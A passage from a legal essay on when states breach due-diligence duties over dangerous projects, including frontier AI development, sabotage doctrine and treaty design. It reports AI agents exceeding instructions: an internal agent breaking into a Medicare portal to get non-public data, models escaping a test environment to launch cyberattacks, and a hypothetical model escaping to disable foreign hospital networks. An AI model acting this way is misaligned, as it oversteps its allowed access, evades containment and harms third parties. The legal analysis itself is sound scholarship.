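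The argument against anticipatory countermeasures follows from their purpose, which is to bring a state back into compliance. That is impossible if the state has not yet breached its obligation. Proof is also a problem, because if an anticipatory measure works, the breach never happens and nobody can show that it would have. The target will probably see the measure as an unprovoked violation and may respond with countermeasures of its own.

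The analogy with self-defence is also weaker for carelessness than for hostile operations. An army massing at a border gives some sign of what it will do and when, but a plant with a 2% chance of exploding each year does not. On almost any day, an explosion there is not imminent, so even a rule that allowed countermeasures against imminent wrongs would rarely cover such a plant.

On the conduct view, the neighbour does not need such a rule, since the neglect is itself the earlier wrong. Critics may fairly answer that this allows anticipatory action under another name. The main example in *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence*, a *Texas Law Review* essay, gives a reason to worry about that. State B incites violence in state A through computers in state C. A cannot identify the culprit but can tell C about the harm. If C knowingly lets it continue, C breaches its own duty of diligence, and A may take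 countermeasures against C.

*A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence* warns that this solution could be worse than the problem. If the duty included monitoring networks, many developing countries would breach it because they lack the means to comply. Their accusers could then take countermeasures, and each round might provoke another. States that took countermeasures might also put less effort into shared institutions and get used to breaking rules. The essay concedes that nobody knows how large these effects would be. But its example involves harm that is already occurring, and a duty that a state can breach without any harm would give accusers many more occasions to act.

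### What a state can do without a breach

In the meantime, the neighbour can still protest, offer to negotiate, or propose joint inspections without having to accuse the host of anything.

The neighbour can also respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as expelling diplomats or cutting off voluntary aid. These acts can do serious harm. If the plant depends on a catalyst that only the neighbour makes, and no treaty obliges the neighbour to sell it, the neighbour can stop selling it. Exceptions in some treaties, such as the security exceptions in the main agreement on trade in goods, may also permit restrictions that look like breaches. The United Nations Security Council can order measures against a threat to the peace without finding that anyone has broken the law, although any of its five permanent members can block them.

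Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, is less optimistic about retorsion. He describes sanctions and expulsions as lawful but often inadequate responses to states that steal or corrupt another country's AI training data. They penalise the offending state afterwards without protecting the asset, and they cannot replace a shared finding that the state broke the law. The first objection applies less to the plant, because the neighbour could stop its exports in 2028, before anyone is hurt.

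#### Orders from a court

If a court has jurisdiction, provisional measures may be the best option. The International Court of Justice can order them without first deciding that the other side is in breach. The claimant must show that the rights it relies on are at least plausible, and that they face an urgent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment. Even on the event view, the host's duty binds it before the disaster, so the neighbour already has a right that the Court can protect.

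An order also creates a new duty. If the Court ordered the host in 2028 to resume inspections at once and the host refused, the host would breach the order on the day it failed to comply, whether or not the plant ever leaked. The neighbour could then rely on an early breach that does not depend on Article 14(3). The ILC Articles bar countermeasures while a case is pending before a court with binding powers, but only if the wrongful act has ceased, so the neighbour could still take them if the host kept defying the order.

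Jurisdiction is the weakness, because the Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority in some form. A host state that expects criticism of its most valuable industry has an obvious reason to refuse that authority.

#### The plea of necessity

Of these options, only necessity, under Article 25, excuses the neighbour for breaking an obligation even if the host has done nothing wrong. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state cannot rely on necessity if it helped to create the situation or if the obligation excludes it.

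Suppose a dam in the host state is visibly collapsing, and the neighbour can save a town only by closing a canal gate that a treaty obliges it to keep open. If closing the gate merely delays barges, a plea of necessity would probably succeed, regardless of whether the host had neglected the dam. But the neighbour might still have to compensate the barge owners' state, since Article 27 leaves open whether compensation is owed for material loss.

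Necessity is much harder to plead when nobody can say when the danger will materialise. In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea partly because the ecological dangers were neither sufficiently established nor imminent when Hungary stopped work in 1989. The Court accepted that a distant peril might count as imminent if it was certain to come about. A plant with a 2% annual chance of exploding has about a 64% chance of doing so within fifty years, so an explosion is likely but not certain. Kurosaki reaches a similar conclusion about hidden damage to AI systems, where nobody may be able to demonstrate the threat for months or years.

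A state can plead necessity in a real emergency, as supporters of the event view can point out, but the plea becomes available late. By the time a peril is plainly imminent, there may be nothing useful left to do, and a state that acts sooner will struggle to show that its measure was the only way to avert the peril.

### How much an early breach would permit

An early breach would allow the neighbour only limited countermeasures. The easiest breach to prove is a missing risk assessment. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina received only a declaration for Uruguay's procedural failures. A countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, and before any accident the injury is mainly the loss of information and of a chance to object. Suspending a data-sharing agreement or withholding a modest payment would probably be proportionate, but disabling the plant probably would not.

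The purpose of countermeasures supports the same conclusion. The host can end this breach by carrying out a proper assessment, even if it then decides to go ahead with the plant. Unless the host still owed reparation, the neighbour would then have to lift its countermeasures, although the plant might be no safer than before.

Extreme danger could arguably justify a stronger response, because Article 51 refers to the gravity of the wrong and the rights in question as well as the injury. Failing to assess a plant that could kill a million people is graver than failing to assess a car park. Proportionality also gives states some latitude in practice. Deeks thinks that if Russia had manipulated voting records in an American election, the United States could have responded by temporarily disabling a server used by the Russian Foreign Ministry. But that wrong would have been deliberate and complete.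 It is much less clear that a state may count harm that has not happened, and may never happen, as part of the injury it has suffered.

What the neighbour may demand, and how hard it may press, therefore depends on which breach it can prove.

| Breach before any harm | What would end it | Response that is probably proportionate |
|---|---|---|
| No risk assessment | A proper assessment | Suspending a similar procedural duty or a modest payment |
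| No inspections of a plant known to be unsafe | Adequate precautions, perhaps with a halt until they are in place | Suspending significant trade or aviation rights |
| Work on a project that a treaty prohibits | Ending the work | Stronger pressure, possibly including temporary interference with the project |

The responses in the last column are estimates, because no court has ruled on countermeasures against a purely preventive failure. The middle row also applies only if the conduct view, or the broad version of the wording view, is correct. A state that wants a rival to abandon a project needs a breach that only abandonment would end, and a missing assessment or poor supervision can normally be corrected without abandoning the project.

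## Whether an unfinished AI project is already wrongful

The idea of sabotaging a rival's AI project comes from strategists rather than lawyers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states threatened by a rival's superintelligence project to disable it before it nears completion, covertly if they can and by attacking data centres if they must. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

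They think such a project threatens other states because the state building it might lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or might keep control and use the AI to dominate its rivals.

A rival state can invoke a duty to prevent harm only against the danger that the host state will lose control of its AI system. A host that builds a powerful system safely has taken the care the duty requires, even if other states fear the result. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one. A rival that fears domination could therefore probably accuse the host of a breach only if a treaty banned the project or the host actually threatened force.

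Hendrycks and colleagues also expect sabotage whenever any rival believes that a project poses an unacceptable risk. They may be right about how governments will behave, but a countermeasure requires an actual breach, so a mistaken belief does not justify one.

### What lawyers have said about sabotage

The American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered a milder version of the idea in a 2024 book chapter. They asked whether the United States could lawfully use cyber operations to corrupt or block the data that China uses for AI research. They summarise the chapter in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*.

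They found little that China had done wrong. AI research is extremely unlikely to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not rely on self-defence. In most cases it is also not a prohibited intervention, which involves coercing another state over matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. The United States would therefore usually have no earlier wrongful act by China to justify countermeasures.

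But Corn and Jensen also concluded that the United States might not need a justification. They could not identify a rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, and they thought a carefully limited operation might be neither a use of force nor an intervention. They said they were not advocating such an operation.

This conclusion depends on how far sovereignty protects computer systems, which governments disagree about. Kurosaki distinguishes three groups. France and the African Union, which has 55 member states, consider it a violation for a state to access systems on another state's territory without authorisation. Most Western governments look for physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with governmental functions. Britain does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty has formed in this area yet, and the United States has avoided committing itself. An operation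 that secretly spoiled a training run would therefore be unlawful from the outset on the French position, but perhaps not on the British one.

If sabotage does break a rule, the saboteur needs an excuse. Corn and Jensen looked for one in the rules against force and coercion, but those rules do not cover a government that merely fails to supervise a dangerous project. If that failure breaches a duty to prevent harm, the saboteur has a ground for countermeasures, and Corn and Jensen's conclusion does not rule it out.

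### Which duties might cover an AI project

A rival that alleges a lack of due diligence must identify the obligation it says was breached. According to Verfassungsblog's discussion of the 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice treated due diligence as the standard for fulfilling some other obligation, not as an obligation in itself.

Of the duties that might apply, the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm is the best developed. The 2025 opinion concerns the environment, so it would apply directly only to an AI project that endangered the environment, for instance because an escaped system might open the valves of a chemical plant beside a border river. It does not cover damage to hospital computers or banks.

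Lawyers dispute whether the ICJ's reasoning on climate change should extend to other harms. In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), Jensen expects some states to borrow the Court's language for cyber operations and thinks this would greatly enlarge their duties. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* accepts a much narrower duty in cyberspace, with no obligation to monitor networks, a high threshold of harm and a strict requirement of knowledge. Private companies carry out most activity in cyberspace, so the environmental standard would require governments to supervise them far more closely than many do now.

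Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, expressed similar doubts in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*. He urged the Commission to be cautious about using environmental law as a template, because some of its rules may be too specific to that field. He noted that the International Law Association had discontinued its study group on due diligence because it could not find a workable method for comparing different fields.

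There is a good argument on the other side, based on paragraph 272 of the climate opinion, where the Court traced the environmental duty back to *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel*. *Corfu Channel* was about mines and warships, not pollution. If the environmental duty grew out of a general duty not to let one's territory be a source of harm to others, it would be odd for that general duty to cover fumes but not an escaped AI system. Just Security takes a similar position, though it says only that states "arguably" have to exercise care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents on their territory.

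But duties with a shared origin can differ in content. UNIDIR derives two conditions from *Corfu Channel*: the state must know of a potential harm to another state's rights, and reasonable action must have a real possibility of preventing or minimising it. Neither condition involves a formal risk assessment or advance notice to the neighbours. The basic duty of care therefore seems easier to extend to AI than the specific duties to assess and notify. This is a disadvantage for a rival state, because breaches of the specific duties are the easiest to prove and date.

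In 2015 a United Nations group of governmental experts also agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. Some states consider this norm binding. A further report in 2021 explained that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware, or has been notified in good faith, that such an act is under way. The norm would hardly cover an AI project that has not yet led to an attack.

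### A dated example

Suppose a private company in the host state builds an AI model that can carry out research with little supervision, and a rival state is watching the project.

- 1 March 2027: the company tells the host government about its plans.
- 1 June 2027: the company reports its own estimate that the model has a 3% chance of escaping during the project and seriously damaging computer systems abroad.
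- 1 September 2027: training begins. Nobody outside the company has assessed the risk, and the government has not asked for an assessment.
- 1 December 2027: the company starts using the unfinished model for its own research.
- 10 February 2028: the model escapes and disables hospital networks in the rival state.
- 13 February 2028: the company shuts down the last copy outside its control.

Suppose also that an outside assessor would have found the flaw that let the model escape, so the government's neglect made a difference.

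On the event view, if the host has a duty to prevent serious damage abroad, it does not breach that duty until 10 February, although by then it has known about the risk for eight months. The breach then lasts three days. After the company has contained the model, the rival can still claim reparation, but the host no longer has a breach to stop.

On the conduct view, the host is probably in breach from 1 September. The project was only a plan in March and endangered no one, and the government needed time to respond to the estimate it received in June. By September it had had three months to respond, yet it let the training start without any precautions. A court might prefer 1 December if the model could not do anything dangerous until the company gave it real work. Containing the model would not necessarily end this breach. If the government still required no precautions for the company's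 next model, the rival could go on demanding them.

On the wording view, the date of breach depends on what the host promised. A duty to take all appropriate measures would be breached in September, at least on the broad version of the view, and a duty to prevent the damage would be breached in February. A customary duty has no agreed text, so the date could be either.

The event could occur earlier in the escape if the duty were different. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that left their confined test environment in July 2026 and carried out cyberattacks. Their developers had not anticipated the departure. If states had a duty to prevent AI systems from leaving such environments, the departure itself would be the event, even if the models then did nothing.

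The table shows when the host in the example would breach each candidate duty.

| Candidate duty | Event view | Conduct view | Wording view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent serious damage abroad, if this covers AI | 10 February 2028 | 1 September 2027 | Either date, depending on the terms of the duty |
| Prevent significant environmental harm | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Not knowingly allow cyberattacks from its territory, if binding | 10 February 2028 at the earliest, and only if the host knew of the attack and did too little | The same | The same |
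| Assess the risk before the project starts, if this covers AI | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| Prevent training that a treaty prohibits | 1 September 2027 | Between March and September 2027 | 1 September 2027 |

The government did not breach the environmental duty, because the known risk was to computers, not the environment. Under the conduct view, the breach of the treaty duty can be dated only to some point between March and September, because the government learned of the plans in March and could have stopped them at any time before September.

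If the rival wanted to take countermeasures in January 2028, it would do best to rely on the missing assessment, since on all three views that breach occurred in September. But it would first have to show that states have a customary duty to assess AI projects. Whether most of these duties apply to AI is at least as doubtful as when the host would breach them.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent got into a foreign government's computer system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both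 public and non-public data.

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of its agents' test and training runs. It did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, and it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff did not notice the message until the following afternoon. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

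If Australia brought a claim against the United States, OpenAI's home state, it would not have to argue about Article 14(3), because the event has happened and the United States could be in breach on any of the three views. The other elements of the claim would be much harder to establish.

Because OpenAI is a private company, Australia would have to rely on the American government's own failure to supervise it. Australia would also have to identify a duty that binds the United States, and UNIDIR reports that states still disagree about whether due diligence is legally binding in cyberspace.

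Knowledge would be another obstacle. OpenAI itself seems not to have known about the intrusion for almost eight weeks, so Australia could hardly show that the American government knew about it at the time. Australia could argue instead that the government should have known that companies' internal agents might break into foreign systems. The escape of the two OpenAI models would not help prove this, because it happened the following month, but it would help in a claim about a later incident, which the government could no longer easily call unforeseeable. Oyarzábal says that technological capability raises the standard of what a state ought to know.

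Even with proof of knowledge, Australia would have to show which reasonable precaution was missing, such as a rule requiring companies to isolate agents that lack the usual safeguards. If the duty covers only significant or serious harm, an intrusion into a statistics portal probably falls below the threshold. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia could perhaps claim the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, but only if it first established a breach.

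The delay in telling Australia might support a separate complaint. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) argues that OpenAI was responsible for informing the government once it found out. But that is the company's duty. *Corfu Channel* would help Australia only if the American government knew of a continuing danger to Australian systems and failed to warn of it.

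Australia has pursued the matter mainly in other ways. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure. In November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety obligations, refusing independent checks or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

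A review by government agencies also suggested a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. These requirements are close to Ago's two conditions, an event and a lack of care. By contrast, the proposed penalties for refusing an independent check would not depend on harm. Australia therefore seems to want both kinds of rule for companies, and states could also adopt both for themselves.

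### Taking care when experts disagree

In the example, the host government had the company's own estimate of the risk. Governments will often have several estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

The climate opinion is only a partial guide here. In paragraph 254 the Court said that how much care a state owes depends partly on how much scientists know and how urgent the problem is. It called the standard for national measures to cut emissions stringent because the best available science showed, with very high confidence, that the risks grow with every increment of warming. AI experts have not reached a comparable consensus on how likely a developer is to lose control of a system.

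That does not excuse a government from acting. The Court also held that a state may not disregard plausible indications of risk, and Völkerrechtsblog connects this with threats of serious or irreversible harm. In its resolution on the environment beyond national jurisdiction, the Institute of International Law (2025), an association of scholars and practitioners, counts a low probability of disastrous effects as a risk. If the same approach applied to AI, a government could not ignore a danger just because most experts thought it unlikely.

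Sometimes the disagreement does not affect what the government should do. Suppose some experts put the chance of an AI accident that kills 100,000 people abroad at 5%, and others put it at 0.01%. The expected number of deaths is then 5,000 or 10. A $20 million safeguard that would remove the risk is worth having on either estimate, because even on the lower one it costs $2 million per expected death prevented. The disagreement matters more if the only way to remove the risk is to halt the project at a cost of $50 billion, which is $10 million per expected death prevented on the higher estimate and $5 billion on the lower one.

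A court could therefore find a government careless for refusing cheap precautions, even if the court did not decide which experts were right. It would have more trouble finding the government careless for letting a project continue, unless the evidence for the higher estimate was strong.

It could also examine how the government handled the disagreement. A careful government would ask the developer for its test results, find out why the experts disagreed and record its reasons. A government that relied on the most reassuring adviser and inquired no further would be hard to defend. But care cannot require a government to act on every alarming prediction. Incidents like the Medicare breach are good evidence that agents can exceed their instructions, but not that a catastrophe is coming.

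No general rule sets an acceptable level of risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that governments in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control. A court could not simply apply Compton's limit to a danger to foreign hospitals, because it was a scientist's judgement about a danger to the whole world. But it shows that officials can set a limit before they go ahead, and a government that never did so would struggle to prove that it had weighed the risk.

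### Whether voluntary standards count

A court could also compare a government's precautions with common standards. The International Court of Justice accepted in paragraph 287 of its climate opinion that non-binding standards can help to show what due diligence requires. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, is a useful test of how far that principle extends. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

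The Accord is good evidence that outside audits are feasible. If six leading companies can hire outside auditors in 2026, the host in the example would struggle to argue that an outside assessment was an unreasonable demand in September 2027. The Accord also suggests that the American government and the companies regard the risks as serious enough to need independent checks.

The Accord is weaker evidence of what international law requires, because the Court was discussing relevant *international* rules and standards, and the Accord is an arrangement between one government and six companies. France or China could say that it never agreed to the Accord. A poorer state could add that due diligence depends on resources, although this excuse would not help a state that is home to one of the richest AI companies.

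The United States might also cite the Accord as proof of due diligence, but signing it would not be enough, because due diligence includes enforcing rules as well as adopting them. A court would want to know whether the auditors could see the most dangerous internal systems, and what the government did when a company ignored the auditors. The timetable leaves some doubt about enforcement. Companies have to hire auditors by 31 December, but the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor who starts work in early January will have no agreed minimum to apply.

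The United States would not breach international law merely because a company missed the December deadline, since neither the company nor the government owes that commitment to another state. A rival state could use the missed deadline only as evidence that the government was not supervising the company properly.

If voluntary standards are used as evidence, however, a government may not adopt one for fear that other states will later hold it to that standard. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a voluntary commitment as one piece of evidence among several and by examining governments that made no commitments just as closely.

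### Treaties that make the training itself the breach

States could avoid much of this argument by prohibiting the training itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, takes this approach. It would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits, partly by tracking AI chips. A party that carelessly let a company exceed the training limit would be in breach even on the event view, and even if the model was harmless.

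The exact date would still depend on the treaty's wording. Suppose a treaty limits the computation used in a training run, and the company in the example starts a run on 1 September and passes the limit on 20 October. If the treaty prohibits exceeding the limit, the event occurs on 20 October, and the earlier weeks are preparation, as building the dam was in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. If it prohibits starting any run that the developer intends to take past the limit, the event occurs on 1 September. The second rule gives other states more time to respond, but they would have to prove what the company intended.

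Drafters would also have to consider what happens after training. If the treaty bans only training, the breach may be over once the run ends, even though the company still has the model. A rival state could perhaps demand that the model be deleted as reparation. If the treaty also bans possessing the model, the breach continues until the company deletes it.

By contrast, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these subjects necessarily involves a ban on building anything.

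If states turned the Compact into binding duties, the host in the example might breach them by failing to disclose the 3% estimate in June or by allowing the training to start in September without an independent check. But it could correct both failures and still let the company continue. A rival that wanted to end the project would have a much stronger basis for demanding that under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, because the host could comply only by stopping the training.

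Prime Minister Andy Burnham also wants states to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. If this became a binding duty, it would revive the dispute over Article 14(3). On the event view, a state would breach the duty only when somebody lost control of a system, and by then it may be too late to respond. On the conduct view, the state would already be in breach if it allowed a company to train a system without adequate means of control.

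A non-binding Compact would not create any new breach, but it could help define due care. It would probably carry more weight than the White House Accord because many governments would have agreed to it.

A ban is also of little use if nobody can tell whether a state is obeying it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the major powers would voluntarily halt their AI programmes, because militaries want the capabilities that a halt would prevent, and they consider a treaty without verification ineffective. They suggest that AI systems might one day inspect code on site and report only whether a facility complies, without revealing its secrets. Reliable inspections would also make a rival less likely to take countermeasures against a breach that never happened.

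A treaty binds only the states that join it. If the host in the example did not join, the rival would have to rely on the customary duties and persuade others that they apply to AI.
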